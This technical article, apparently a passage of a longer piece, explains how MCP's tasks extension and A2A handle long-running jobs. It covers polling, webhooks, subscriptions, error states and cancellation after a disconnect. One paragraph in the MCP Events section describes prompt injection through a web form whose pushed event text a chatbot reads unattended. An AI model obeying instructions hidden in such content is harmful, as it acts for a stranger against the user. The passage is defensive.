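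| `pollIntervalMs` | Optional: how long the server would like the client to wait between checks, in milliseconds |

The server can change the last two while the job runs. When the client checks on the task, the server adds any field that goes with the task's current state: `inputRequests` for questions it needs answered, `result` for a completed task, or `error` for a failed one.

### The 40 repositories, message by message

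The client sends the same tool call as before, with one addition. In the request's metadata, it declares that it supports tasks:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "migrate_repositories",
    "arguments": { "library": "example-lib", "version": "3.0" },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {
        "extensions": { "io.modelcontextprotocol/tasks": {} }
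      }
    }
  }
}
```

The server sees that 40 repositories will take a while, creates a task and answers at once:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "task",
    "taskId": "b7c1f0d4-52e9-4a6b-9d3e-81f6a2c05e77",
    "status": "working",
    "createdAt": "2026-12-01T09:00:00Z",
    "lastUpdatedAt": "2026-12-01T09:00:00Z",
    "ttlMs": 86400000,
    "pollIntervalMs": 60000
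  }
}
```

The client recognises a task by its `resultType`, which would be `complete` for an ordinary result. Request 7 is now over, and no connection has to stay open.

The server must store the task where `tasks/get` can find it before sending this response. Chang and McCaffrey introduced this rule because a client that looked up a new task and found nothing couldn't tell whether the server had lost it or hadn't created it yet. The rule slows down the first response on systems that take time to copy a new record to all their machines, but that delay seems minor for a three-hour job.

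The host saves the task ID to disk. Then it waits a minute and asks:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 8,
  "method": "tasks/get",
  "params": { "taskId": "b7c1f0d4-52e9-4a6b-9d3e-81f6a2c05e77" }
}
```

This request needs the same metadata as the first one. On Streamable HTTP, the client must also put the task ID in the `Mcp-Name` header so that a load balancer can route the request to the copy of the server that holds the task. Even with a stateless protocol, the server has to keep each task's state, so its copies need either a shared store or a load balancer that reads this header.

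The host repeats the question every minute. At minute 37 it gets this answer:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 44,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "taskId": "b7c1f0d4-52e9-4a6b-9d3e-81f6a2c05e77",
    "status": "working",
    "statusMessage": "Updating repository 9 of 40",
    "createdAt": "2026-12-01T09:00:00Z",
    "lastUpdatedAt": "2026-12-01T09:36:00Z",
    "ttlMs": 86400000,
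    "pollIntervalMs": 60000
  }
}
```

`resultType` is `complete` even though the migration isn't, because the field describes the answer to `tasks/get`. The migration's state is in `status`. This is easy to get wrong, and two examples in SEP-2663 set `resultType` to `task` for jobs that have already ended.

At minute 40 the user closes the laptop and the polling stops. Nothing breaks, because no request has to stay open between checks, and the server keeps working. At minute 100 the host reads the saved ID and asks again, and the answer is "Updating repository 23 of 40". The user can now ask the server to cancel the task. If the mistake in the instructions turns out to be harmless and the user lets the job finish, the check at minute 180 returns the result:

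```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 127,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "taskId": "b7c1f0d4-52e9-4a6b-9d3e-81f6a2c05e77",
    "status": "completed",
    "createdAt": "2026-12-01T09:00:00Z",
    "lastUpdatedAt": "2026-12-01T12:00:00Z",
    "ttlMs": 86400000,
    "pollIntervalMs": 60000,
    "result": {
      "content": [
        { "type": "text", "text": "Updated 40 of 40 repositories" }
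      ],
      "isError": false
    }
  }
}
```

The inner `result` is what the original call would have returned if the client had kept the connection open for three hours, and the host passes it to the model in the same way. If this response is lost, the host can request it again, since `tasks/get` only reads the record.

An SDK can hide all of this from the programmer. According to its Model Context Protocol documentation, the official C# SDK has a function that makes the tool call, polls at the interval the server suggests, passes any questions to the application and returns the final result. The calling code looks like code for an open request, so the developer gets a stored task but still writes one call and receives one result. But if the program restarts before the function returns, the function call is lost, and the new process can resume the job only if the task ID was saved elsewhere.

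Like any stored record, a task can stay at `working` after the program behind it has crashed. The `lastUpdatedAt` field can help detect this. A repository takes four and a half minutes, so a timestamp that is 20 minutes old probably means trouble, but it isn't proof, because the maintainers don't require servers to refresh the field on any schedule. Tasks can also be lost if the store isn't durable. The C# SDK includes an in-memory store, meant for development and testing, that loses its tasks on restart.

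### Three designs in nine months

MCP's tasks changed twice between October 2025 and July 2026:

| | Proposal, October 2025 | MCP 2025-11-25 | Extension, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who creates the task ID | Client | Server | Server |
| Who chooses background execution | Client asks, server may ignore it | Client asks, if the tool allows it | Server, if the client supports tasks |
| How the client gets the result | `tasks/result`, once the task is `completed` | `tasks/result`, which waits until the task ends | Inside the `tasks/get` response |
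| Status after a tool error | `completed` | `failed` | `completed` |
| Status after a JSON-RPC error | `failed` | `failed` | `failed` |
| What can become a task | Any request | Tool calls, and some requests from server to client | Tool calls |

(For requests from server to client, the roles in the November 2025 column are reversed.)

Bansal and Chang had a good reason for letting the client create the ID. If the response to the first request was lost, the client could resend the request with the same ID, and the server could reject it as a duplicate instead of starting a second migration. The proposal allowed servers to check for duplicates but didn't require it. But a server in front of an existing job system had to keep a list matching each client's ID to the system's own job number. Having the server create the ID removed the need for that list, but it also removed the safe retry. A client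 that loses the first response now has no ID to ask about, and calling the tool again may start the migration twice.

The designers also wanted tasks to work with every type of request. They had rejected an earlier design that covered only tools, because reading a large resource or waiting for a user can also take a long time. The extension covers only tool calls, though it leaves room for other types of request. The main obstacle to adding them is a separate rule that bars servers from sending clients unsolicited requests. If the client held the task, for instance while a user filled in a form, the server would have to poll the client, and every poll would break the rule.

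### Why the November 2025 design didn't last

Chang and McCaffrey attribute the redesign partly to a fragile capability check. In the November 2025 version, a server declared whether it accepted tool calls as tasks. Each tool could mark tasks as required, optional or forbidden, with forbidden as the default. A client that wanted to run the migration in the background had to check the server's declaration, fetch the list of tools and find the migration tool's mark before deciding whether to add a `task` parameter. It couldn't just add the parameter to every call, because it could expect an error if it included the parameter for a tool that forbade tasks or omitted it for one that required them.

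Fetching the result was worse. `tasks/result` didn't answer until the task ended, though a client could poll with `tasks/get` and ask for the result afterwards. If the migration needed a decision from the user at minute 20, however, the server had no open stream on which to send the question, so the client was supposed to call `tasks/result` early to give it one. After the user answered, that call stayed open for the remaining 160 minutes unless the client disconnected and went back to polling. Vaswani thinks this defeated the purpose of using tasks, which were designed to avoid long connections. In the extension, the server includes the question in an ordinary `tasks/get` response, and the client replies with a separate request, `tasks/update`.

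The remaining problem arose when MCP dropped sessions. The old version let a client list its tasks, and a server could use the session to work out which tasks belonged to which client. Without sessions, a server with no user accounts could not safely provide that list, so the extension leaves it out.

The redesign seems right on all of these points. A client now sends one declaration and needs one method to follow a task from start to finish. The change did cause problems for the few developers who had already built on the old version, because the two are incompatible. An old client that calls `tasks/result` on a new server gets a "method not found" error.

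### The server decides

The biggest change is who decides whether a call runs in the background. In 2025 the client asked for a task. Now the client only declares that it can handle one, and the server is what Chang and McCaffrey call the "sole decider".

The server usually has more information about the job than the client. If all 40 repositories already have the new version of the library, the server can return an ordinary result within a second, but the client can't predict that. A developer whose tool gets slower can also start returning tasks without changing the tool's description or waiting for clients to call it differently.

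An earlier proposal, #1905, would have kept the client's request for a task and let the server return an immediate result when it had one, without breaking anything. Chang and McCaffrey chose the more radical change because tasks were still experimental and because they wanted tasks to be a normal part of MCP for any long-running operation instead of a special mode.

The client can still prevent the server from creating a task. It declares support separately on every request, and if it omits the declaration, the server must either return an ordinary result or refuse the call. But the client can no longer ask for a task, so a user who is about to close the laptop can't tell the server to run the next call in the background. A server that never creates tasks still complies fully with the extension.

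This matters because the server has no information about how long the client will wait. Suppose a server's developer decides that calls under two minutes don't need a task. A 90-second call from a client with a 60-second limit will then fail, even though both sides support tasks and a task would have prevented the failure. The developer can avoid this by having the server create a task for any call that might take more than a few seconds.

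The host also gets less warning of how a call will behave. Bansal and Chang argued that an application needs to know what to expect from a call to choose between blocking, showing a spinner and letting the user carry on. In the November 2025 version, the marks on tools gave the host a hint before the call. Now the host finds out when the response arrives, which is soon enough if the server immediately returns a task, but too late to help if the server blocks.

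Creating too many tasks also slows down short calls. With the C# SDK's standard setup, every tool call from a client that supports tasks becomes a task, and the server writes a record to the store before the tool starts. A lookup that takes a fifth of a second then needs that write and at least one extra request. If the client waits a second before its first check, the lookup takes about six times as long as it should. It would be better to start every call normally and switch to a task if it hasn't finished after a few seconds. The protocol allows this because the server doesn't have to choose the type of response until it sends one. However, the C# SDK's ordinary tools can't switch partway through, so a developer has to write a custom handler.

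Users probably gain on balance, because most don't know which tools are slow and the old check was so awkward that few clients would have got it right. But the change went further than necessary. If clients could state how long they are willing to wait, the server could still decide and would make fewer bad decisions.

### When "completed" means that nothing worked

Suppose the migration tool can't log in to the company's code host, so it updates no repositories and returns a message with the reason. MCP tools flag such a result with `isError: true`. The task would have ended as `failed` in the November 2025 version, but it ends as `completed` in the extension.

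The extension classes tool errors as `completed` because `tasks/get` should return exactly what the original call would have returned. A tool error is a normal result, and the model should read it because it may be able to correct the arguments and try again. The extension keeps `failed` for cases where the call itself broke down and there is no result to read, for example because the request was malformed or the server's code hit an uncaught error. This is a return to the October 2025 proposal, which also classed tool errors as `completed`.

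A `completed` task can still contain a tool error, so a host that shows a green tick for every `completed` task will show one for a migration that hit an error and changed nothing. Code carried over from the November 2025 version is especially likely to make this mistake if it waits for `failed` to detect tool errors. Checking `isError` fixes this, but the tool's developer still has to decide what counts as an error, such as when 37 repositories succeed and three fail. The same bug can also produce either `completed` or `failed`, depending on whether the developer's code catches it and turns it into a tool error.

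Checking on a task can go wrong too, which is separate from anything that happens to the job:

| What went wrong | What the client gets from `tasks/get` |
|---|---|
| The tool reported an error | A `completed` task with `isError: true` in its result |
| A JSON-RPC error ended the call | A `failed` task with the error attached |
| The task ID is wrong, or the server has deleted the record | Error -32602 and no task |
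| The server had an internal fault while answering | Error -32603 and no task |
| The client didn't declare support for tasks | Error -32021 and no task |

Error -32602 doesn't mean that the migration failed. It may have finished perfectly well before the server deleted the record.

SEP-2663 and the June 2026 text of the extension both give the last number in the table as -32003. The maintainers changed it before the final release, according to Model Context Protocol's *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28*, so a client copied from the proposal's examples will check for a code that up-to-date servers don't send.

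### What three hours of polling costs

If a job lasts *T* seconds and the host checks every *p* seconds, it sends *T*/*p* requests. A change is equally likely at any point between two checks, so the host learns of it *p*/2 seconds late on average and *p* seconds late at worst. The three-hour migration lasts 10,800 seconds:

| Interval | Requests | Average delay | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|
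| 1 second | 10,800 | 0.5 seconds | 1 second |
| 5 seconds | 2,160 | 2.5 seconds | 5 seconds |
| 60 seconds | 180 | 30 seconds | 60 seconds |
| 5 minutes | 36 | 2.5 minutes | 5 minutes |

The number of requests times the average delay is always *T*/2, so halving the delay doubles the requests.

None of these numbers is a concern for a single user, because each check is a small request that reads one record and doesn't involve the model. In the earlier example, where the model did the checking, the same 180 checks used about 12.2 million tokens. The load matters more on a busy server. With 1,000 migrations running at once, polling every 5 seconds produces 200 requests a second, and polling every 60 seconds produces about 17.

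A server can get most of the benefit of short intervals with far fewer requests by changing `pollIntervalMs` while the task runs. The migration server tracks how many repositories are left. If it suggests 60 seconds for the first 170 minutes and 5 seconds for the last ten, the host sends 290 requests instead of 2,160 and still receives the result an average of 2.5 seconds after it is ready. This doesn't help with events the server can't predict, such as a question for the user at minute 20. The server may also slow down clients that poll more often than it suggested.

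Servers should always suggest a polling interval, because the field is optional and the client has to choose its own if the server omits it. The sample code in the C# documentation falls back to one second, which would mean 10,800 requests for this job.

Polling is practical for a single three-hour job, though Bansal and Chang expected continuous polling to become impractical for jobs that take hours. Polling once a minute takes 180 small requests, a negligible load for a web server, and delays the result by an average of 30 seconds, which hardly matters after three hours. Polling looks worse when a job lasts for days, when a server has many clients, or when the result is urgent. It also can't reach a user whose laptop is closed.

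### Who supports it

A task needs support on both sides, and in late 2026 that is still patchy.

Among the official SDKs, C# is ahead. Version 2 has working client and server code for the extension, though it can't yet push status updates. The TypeScript SDK has the least support, with no code for running tasks in version 2.0. On a connection that uses the July 2026 protocol, it rejects `tasks/get` with "method not found", even if the developer has written a handler for it. The Python SDK dropped support for the old version of tasks, according to Model Context Protocol's *Migration Guide*, and Real Python (2026) noted in August that the replacement hadn't arrived.

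Independent developers have filled some of the gaps. Lowin and Nowack (2026) added the extension to FastMCP, a popular Python framework, in *fastmcp-tasks*. Their package can keep tasks in Redis, a shared database, and run the work in separate processes, so a job doesn't depend on the copy of the server that accepted it. They believed in September that it was the first working implementation and that no SDK had one, but the C# SDK now does. The reference implementation listed in SEP-2663 is mcpkit, a Go library. FastestMCP's *Protocol Extensions* covers tasks for the Elixir language, and NexusPHP has client and server code for PHP.

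Applications have been slower to support tasks. Zuplo, which sells a gateway for MCP servers, tracks 22 clients in its *MCP compatibility matrix*. When it last checked them all, at the end of July 2026, only two used the new protocol version that the extension requires, and those were a testing tool and the Python SDK, not applications for ordinary users. Model Context Protocol's *Extension Support Matrix*, the official list of clients and extensions, had 11 clients that month and no column for tasks. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) said in July only that support for the new version was rolling out across Claude products. The company's 24 November announcement, *MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude*, listed tasks as generally available in those products.

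If one side uses version 2 of the C# SDK and the other uses version 1, which had the old kind of tasks, the call runs as an ordinary blocking one even though both sides support something called tasks. That fallback is right for a quick tool, but it means the migration holds a request open for three hours, exposed to all the timeouts that tasks should have prevented, and the user gets no warning.

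A server can instead refuse the call. According to panyam's *Tasks Tutorial*, the mcpkit library lets a developer mark a tool as one that must run as a task. A client without the extension then gets error -32021 and a note of what it lacks. This is clearer than a call that is bound to time out, but the user still can't run the migration. Arcade, a company that sells MCP tools, objects to extensions in general because clients don't have to support them and the server's developer can't control which client a user picks.

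Until more clients support tasks, a developer with a slow tool should probably build a task for clients that declare support, plus start and status tools for the rest. Both can read the same stored record, so the second takes much less work to build than the first.

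## The case for sending updates to the client

Polling works only while the program that polls is running. In the migration, the host stops checking at minute 40, when the user closes the laptop. Suppose that at minute 50 the server finds that repository 12 relies on the old version of the library, and the user must decide whether to skip it. The task changes to `input_required` and the work stops. The user doesn't see the question until minute 100, so 50 minutes are lost. A shorter polling interval wouldn't have helped, because the laptop was closed.

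If the question had reached the user's phone, the delay might have been five minutes. This is the best argument for having the server push updates. But a closed laptop can neither poll nor receive messages, so the update has to go to a machine that stays on, usually a server belonging to the company behind the application. That server can then alert the user or wake the agent.

Polling is also wasteful, because the number of checks grows with the length of the job even when little changes. A host that checks a week-long job once a minute sends 10,080 requests, perhaps to learn of two or three changes. With push, the server sends one message per change. The Model Context Protocol roadmap of November 2026 calls client-side polling expensive and makes push delivery a priority.

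According to an older Model Context Protocol working-group charter, SEP-1686 listed webhook-style completion notices as something to consider later. In the meantime, Bansal and Chang's design let servers notify the client when a task changed state. The FastMCP documentation describes these notifications as an optional way to reduce polling, so a client couldn't rely on them.

### Tasks in A2A

A2A was built for jobs like this. (Its clients are often agents running on servers, which makes them easier to reach than a laptop.) In A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, the task is the basic unit of work, with its own ID and life cycle. Version 1.0 has eight working states, plus a placeholder for an unspecified one:

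| State | Meaning | Can it still change? |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | The agent has accepted the task but not started it | Yes |
| Working | The agent is working on it | Yes |
| Input required | The agent needs an answer from the client | Yes |
| Auth required | The agent needs the client to log in or grant access | Yes |
| Completed | The work is done | No |
| Failed | The work ended in an error | No |
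| Canceled | The agent stopped before finishing | No |
| Rejected | The agent declined the task | No |

This list is longer than MCP's. A2A has a state for queued work, which MCP dropped, and separate states for jobs an agent refused and jobs it tried but failed to complete. In messages, the states have names like `TASK_STATE_SUBMITTED`. Version 1.0 introduced that form and renamed most of the methods, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, so code written for 2025 versions won't handle the new names.

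A client starts a task with `SendMessage`, which by default waits until the task ends or the agent needs something from the client. Vectara's *A2A Protocol* describes the same behaviour for version 0.3. If the client sets `returnImmediately` to true, the agent creates the task and replies at once with the task's ID.

The client can then follow the task in three ways:

- `GetTask` returns the task as it stands now, like `tasks/get` in MCP.
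- `SubscribeToTask` opens a stream on which the agent sends updates until the task ends.
- A webhook receives each update as a separate web request, with no connection open in between.

Every A2A agent must support `GetTask`, but streaming and webhooks are optional. Google Cloud's *Package a2a.v1*, a reference to the protocol's data types, lists a separate yes-or-no field for each option in the agent card, which is an agent's published description of itself.

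Polling code needs care in A2A too. A sample in the documentation for PraisonAI, a framework for building agents, sets `returnImmediately`, then calls `GetTask` once a second. Its loop ends only when the state is completed, failed or cancelled. If the agent rejected the task, or stopped to ask about repository 12, the loop would never end.

A2A's updates can also contain artifacts (the task's outputs), which the agent can send in pieces as it produces them. This would help with Amazon's test runs, because an A2A agent could send each failure as it occurred.

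### The first message on a new subscription

Suppose a client calls `GetTask` just before minute 50 and learns that the agent is working. A moment later, the agent asks about repository 12 and pauses. The client then opens a stream with `SubscribeToTask`, but it misses the question because the agent sent it before the stream opened. The agent won't send anything else until it gets an answer, so the client and agent wait for each other, possibly for days.

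A2A 1.0 prevents this by requiring the first message on the stream to be the task in its current state, so the client immediately sees that the agent needs input. The client can also reconnect safely after a dropped connection, because it can learn the task's current state without knowing which updates it missed.

A client could get the same protection by subscribing first and then calling `GetTask`, but it would have to work out which of the two sources had the newer information. Having the agent send the current state first is simpler, and only the agent's developer has to get it right, rather than the developer of every client.

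If a client tries to subscribe to a task that has already ended, the agent returns an error, and the client fetches the outcome with `GetTask`.

### A webhook for the 40 repositories

Now suppose the migration tool is an A2A agent, and the company behind the user's application has a server at hooks.example.com. The application starts the task and registers the webhook in one request:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
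  "id": 1,
  "method": "SendMessage",
  "params": {
    "message": {
      "messageId": "msg-1",
      "role": "ROLE_USER",
      "parts": [{ "text": "Move our 40 repositories to example-lib 3.0" }]
    },
    "configuration": {
      "returnImmediately": true,
      "taskPushNotificationConfig": {
        "url": "https://hooks.example.com/a2a",
        "authentication": {
          "scheme": "Bearer",
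          "credentials": "a-long-random-secret"
        }
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The agent replies with a task ID, say `mig-7f3a`, and starts work. The user closes the laptop at minute 40. Half a minute later the agent finishes repository 9 and sends an HTTP POST to the webhook, with the secret in a header and this in the body:

```json
{
  "statusUpdate": {
    "taskId": "mig-7f3a",
    "contextId": "ctx-19",
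    "status": {
      "state": "TASK_STATE_WORKING",
      "message": {
        "messageId": "msg-10",
        "role": "ROLE_AGENT",
        "parts": [{ "text": "Finished repository 9 of 40" }]
      },
      "timestamp": "2026-12-01T09:40:30Z"
    }
  }
}
```

The company's server checks the secret, saves the update and replies with a success code. At minute 50 another POST arrives with the state `TASK_STATE_INPUT_REQUIRED` and the question about repository 12. The server sends a notification to the user's phone, and the user answers at minute 55. The server passes the answer on in a new `SendMessage` with the same task ID, and the migration finishes at minute 185 instead of minute 230.

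*How A2A push notifications work*, by the webhook software vendor Svix, explains that the client can also register a webhook later, using the ID of an existing task. This is useful if the user decides at minute 39 to close the laptop, but the agent may have sent an important update before the registration. The client should therefore call `GetTask` once after registering to get the task's current state, just as a new stream starts with that state.

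### Lost, repeated and late deliveries

The company's server may be restarting when an update arrives. A2A requires the agent to attempt each delivery at least once and allows retries, but it leaves the retry schedule to the agent's developer. An agent that gives up after one failed attempt still complies with the protocol, so delivery isn't guaranteed.

Good webhook services do much more. OpenAI, for example, retries its API's webhooks for up to 72 hours, at increasing intervals. In *Event and Webhook Delivery Semantics*, a draft submitted to the internet's main standards body, the independent engineer Panke (2026) proposes a minimal shared set of rules because webhook systems differ on when to retry, what counts as an acknowledgement and how to replay old events.

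Retries create duplicates. If the company's server saves an update but its reply gets lost, the agent receives no confirmation and sends the update again. A repeated "Finished repository 9" is harmless, but a repeated "completed" could publish the new software twice if the application publishes automatically when the migration ends. OpenAI puts an ID on every delivery so that the receiver can detect repeats. An A2A client can compare an update's task ID, state and timestamp with those of updates it has already handled.

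Updates can also arrive in the wrong order. On a stream, A2A agents send events in sequence, and *What's New in A2A Protocol v1.0* notes that if several streams follow one task, they all get the same events in the same order. Webhook deliveries are separate requests, so a later one can arrive first. Suppose the delivery at minute 40.5 fails and the agent retries it at minute 46. The update for repository 10 arrived at minute 45, so an application that displays each update as it arrives would show the count going from 10 back to 9. The application can avoid this by checking the timestamp. It should also ignore any "working" update that arrives after the task has ended, because a finished task can't start again.

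### Forged updates and private addresses

A webhook is an address on the public internet, and anyone who finds it can send it messages. A forged "completed" message might lead the application to publish 40 half-finished repositories, so the client gives the agent a secret when it registers the webhook. The receiver should reject messages without the secret and messages about tasks it never started.

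A shared secret like the one above is the same every time, so someone who sees one delivery, for example in a badly configured log, can forge the next. A signature is safer. The sender uses the secret to compute a code from the message's contents, and sends the code instead of the secret. A stolen code doesn't work for any other message, and if the message includes the time, the receiver can also reject old messages that someone resends.

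An even simpler defence is to treat the webhook as a hint. When a message reports that the migration is complete, the application calls `GetTask` and relies on that response instead. A forged message can then cause only an unnecessary request. The application still gets the speed of push, but it trusts only its own connection to the agent, as it already did.

The agent's owner has the opposite worry, because the client chooses where the agent sends requests. A malicious client could register `http://10.0.0.5/restart`, an address inside the agent's own private network. The firewall keeps outsiders away from that machine but may let the agent through. This attack is called server-side request forgery. The attacker doesn't need to see a reply, since the request alone may trigger an action.

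A2A advises agents to check webhook addresses and refuse private ones. The agent should check the address a name resolves to before each delivery, not just at registration, because an attacker can register a name that leads to a public address and later point it to a private one. The agent should also refuse to follow redirects, as OpenAI's webhooks do, since a public address could redirect it to a private one.

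These rules also exclude the user's laptop, which normally has a private address. The webhook has to point to a server on the public internet, and a developer of a small desktop application may not have one.

### Task subscriptions in MCP

MCP's tasks extension has a push option that doesn't need a public address. The client sends a `subscriptions/listen` request with the IDs of the tasks it wants to follow, and the server sends `notifications/tasks` messages about them. According to panyam, each notification has the same form as the response to `tasks/get`, so it contains the whole task.

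MCP's notification design is a good choice because a client that misses one notification gets everything it needs from the next, and the last one includes the migration's result. In A2A, a status update describes one change, and a client that misses a piece of an artifact has a gap in its output.

But the notifications travel on the response to the `subscriptions/listen` request, a single long-lived stream that Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) introduced with the July version. An MCP server has no address for its clients and can only reply on connections that they open. When the laptop closes at minute 40, the stream breaks and the question at minute 50 isn't delivered, so the client has to call `tasks/get` when it comes back. So a subscription speeds up updates only while the user is there.

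Servers don't have to offer subscriptions, which can be difficult to support. Each subscription occupies a connection for as long as the client is listening, which is awkward on hosting services that run a program only briefly for each request. If a server runs as several copies, the copy that finishes a repository may not be the one that holds the client's stream. Polling needs only a store that every copy can read, but push also needs a way for the copies to alert each other. The official Python SDK lets developers attach a messaging system such as Redis or NATS for this, according to its Model Context Protocol documentation. If the maintainers had made subscriptions compulsory, every small server with a slow tool would have needed that infrastructure.

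### MCP Events

MCP got its first official design for webhooks in late 2026. *Add Events design sketch proposal* (pja-ant, 2026), opened on 9 April, described three ways for a server to tell clients that something has happened: polling, an open stream and signed webhooks. The working group had hoped to have a formal proposal by the end of that month, but the proposal, SEP-3415 (the Events Extension), is dated 5 October 2026 in the Model Context Protocol list of proposals, which now marks it as final.

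"Final" is the status of the proposal, and the extension itself can still change. Under the Model Context Protocol guidelines, an extension moves to beta when a first proposal is accepted, and it needs a second proposal to become stable. *MCP Extensions* allows breaking changes during beta, though they should be rare. To become stable, the extension also needs a client and a server, built independently, that work together.

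Some companies didn't wait to add support for updates. OpenAI's *MCP Events* explains how developers can add subscriptions and webhook delivery to a server so that ChatGPT can react to events. Firerun's *Netlify Events Can Now Trigger ChatGPT Automations* (2026) reports that on 7 October the web hosting company Netlify began sending ChatGPT events for successful deployments, failed builds and submitted forms. Smithery, which connects applications to MCP servers, has a preview that supports webhooks but neither of the other methods.

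Client support is uneven, as the title of *Upstash ships MCP Tasks and Events before the clients support them* (2026) suggests. Shapiro's *The dream of real-time MCP (and what stands in the way)* (2026) describes how the content software company Sanity wanted agents to notice when a person started editing a page, and wait. No client supported streaming events, so Sanity's developers added support to one. ChatGPT accepted only webhooks, and only for chats on the web, in the desktop app's cloud mode and in Dots, another OpenAI product. This makes sense because a chat that runs on OpenAI's servers can receive a webhook after the user has closed the laptop.

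The Events extension doesn't yet settle how an MCP server should announce that a task has finished. It covers things that happen in other systems, such as failed builds on Netlify. A migration server could define its own "migration finished" event, but a host would need a way to match that event to the task it had been polling. The Model Context Protocol roadmap still lists a way to tell clients that work has finished among the things MCP needs. It also warns that tasks, subscriptions and progress notifications could become three separate solutions to the same problem, with different rules for errors and cancellation. The maintainers plan to review how they fit together. The next version of MCP is due on 30 March 2027.

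The design sketch also covers missed events. If a server restarts, it may lose its subscriptions, so the client subscribes again with a cursor that marks the last event it received, and the server can continue from there. The cursor resembles the event IDs that MCP removed from Streamable HTTP in July. It may work better here because one list of events can serve many clients, whereas the old mechanism had to store each request's messages separately.

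Any pushed message that reaches a model also carries a risk of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that the model will read. A stranger could submit such instructions through a form on a Netlify site, and ChatGPT might read them while nobody is watching. A signature doesn't prevent this, because it proves only that Netlify sent the message. The host should trust the contents no more than any other tool result.

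### Is push better than polling?

| | Polling | Open stream | Webhook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual delay | Half the interval | Very short | Short, unless a delivery fails |
| Cost grows with | Time spent waiting | Connections held open | Number of updates |
| The client needs | To be running at each check | To stay connected | A public address that is always on |
| If a message gets lost | The next check makes up for it | The client must reconnect | The client depends on a retry |

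The closed laptop is a weaker argument for webhooks than it first seemed, because a webhook needs a server that is always on, and a company that has one could use it to poll. A server polling once a minute would have found the question about repository 12 by minute 51 and alerted the user's phone just the same. The user needed some part of the application to keep running, and whether that part polled or received webhooks would have changed the time of the alert by a minute at most.

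Wasted requests are also a weak reason to prefer push for most jobs, since checking 1,000 jobs every minute takes only about 17 requests a second. Push is clearly better when the client also needs updates quickly. Learning within a second of every change in 1,000 week-long jobs would take 1,000 polling requests a second all week, but only a few thousand webhooks in total. Push is also better for an agent that shuts down completely between events, since a webhook can wake it and nothing has to run in the meantime.

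Webhooks and polling work best together. Suppose webhooks for the migration arrive almost instantly but 1% of them are permanently lost, and the application also polls once an hour. When the final notice is lost, the application detects completion half an hour late on average, so the average delay across all migrations is 1% of 30 minutes, or 18 seconds. Polling alone, once a minute, gives an average delay of 30 seconds and takes 180 requests instead of three. Webhooks alone require no polling requests, but the application would never detect the completion of one migration in 100.

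That is why systems with push nearly always keep a way to poll. A2A requires `GetTask` but makes webhooks optional, and polling is one of the three methods in MCP Events. Even OpenAI stops retrying after 72 hours. If the receiving server is down for longer than that, notices from the start of the outage are lost, and the application can get those results only by polling.

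## Whether a lost connection should stop the work

When the user closes the laptop at minute 40, the server can stop the migration or carry on. Stopping limits the mistake in the instructions to nine repositories, whereas if the server carries on, the user comes back at minute 100 to 22 incorrectly migrated repositories. But most instructions probably don't contain a mistake, and if the server stops, a user whose instructions were right will come back to find that the job stopped an hour earlier.

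MCP has had both rules, and since July 2026 it has had them at the same time. Which one applies depends on whether the server turned the call into a task.

### Two opposite rules

In March 2025, while Streamable HTTP was still a draft, jspahrsummers (2025) made an edit titled "Disconnection shouldn't be cancellation". The Model Context Protocol transport rules of November 2025 kept that principle. Because connections can drop at any time, a server wasn't supposed to treat a disconnect as a cancelled request. A client that wanted to cancel was supposed to send an explicit notice. Treating disconnects as cancellations would have conflicted with the rest of that version, in which a server could close a connection on purpose and expect the client to reconnect.

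The July 2026 version reversed this. According to the Model Context Protocol page on Streamable HTTP, the server must now treat a request as cancelled when the client closes the response stream. It should stop the work as soon as practical and must not send any more messages about the request.

Hefner and Roth defend the change because each request has its own stream, which they say makes a disconnect "unambiguous". A disconnect does identify which request lost its client, but not why. A user pressing a stop button, a laptop going to sleep and a proxy closing an idle connection can all look the same to the server, and only the first is a decision to cancel.

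A better argument for the new rule is that, with resumption gone, the server can't deliver the result of a broken request, so finishing a search or a calculation wastes computing. (A migration is different because the changed repositories are useful even if the final report is lost.) Another is that stopping makes a retry less dangerous. Under the Model Context Protocol changelog, clients reissue a lost request as a new one, and if the server kept working on the old one, two migrations would run at once. The protection is incomplete because the rule is only that a server *should* stop, and the old migration may still be finishing the ninth repository when the new one starts on the first.

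The rule also makes short timeouts more destructive. Under the Model Context Protocol's cancellation rules, a client that times out closes the stream, which cancels the call, so the client loses the work as well as the answer.

A server may not immediately detect that the laptop was closed at minute 40. A sleeping machine often doesn't close its connections, so the server may detect the disconnect only when a message it sent has gone unacknowledged for long enough, which can take many minutes. A proxy between the two can hide the disconnect for even longer. The migration might get through several more repositories before the server cancels it.

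The problem mostly disappears on stdio because the server runs on the user's own laptop. Closing the lid normally suspends both the client and the server, and both continue when the lid opens. The migration is delayed by an hour, but no work is lost. Quitting the host application, however, ends the job because the client shuts down the server process when it exits.

The effect of a disconnect also depends on the server's software. The official C# SDK gives each tool a cancellation token, an object that signals when the tool should stop. According to its Model Context Protocol documentation, a client disconnect triggers the token if the server runs in stateless mode. If the server keeps sessions, the token lasts as long as the session, so the same tool may keep running after a disconnect. In either mode, the signal has little effect unless the tool's code passes the token to whatever it is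 waiting for.

### Tasks keep running

Once the client has received a task, losing the connection does not stop it. The original request has already ended and there is no response stream left to close, so a client that polls can disconnect between polls without affecting the task. If the client subscribed to updates, closing that stream ends only the subscription.

A2A tasks can also continue after a connection is lost. The A2A Protocol specification allows an agent to keep processing a task after it has replied, and a client can use `GetTask` to fetch the final state after a stream has ended. Since several streams can follow one task, it would make little sense to stop the work for everyone when one stream is lost.

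In MCP, whether a lost connection stops the work can depend, oddly, on the user's application. Suppose a server has a migration tool that creates a task whenever the client supports tasks and blocks otherwise. If a user whose application supports tasks closes the laptop during a migration, the migration continues, but if a colleague with an older application does the same, the server cancels it. Neither user chose this behavior, and probably neither application mentions it.

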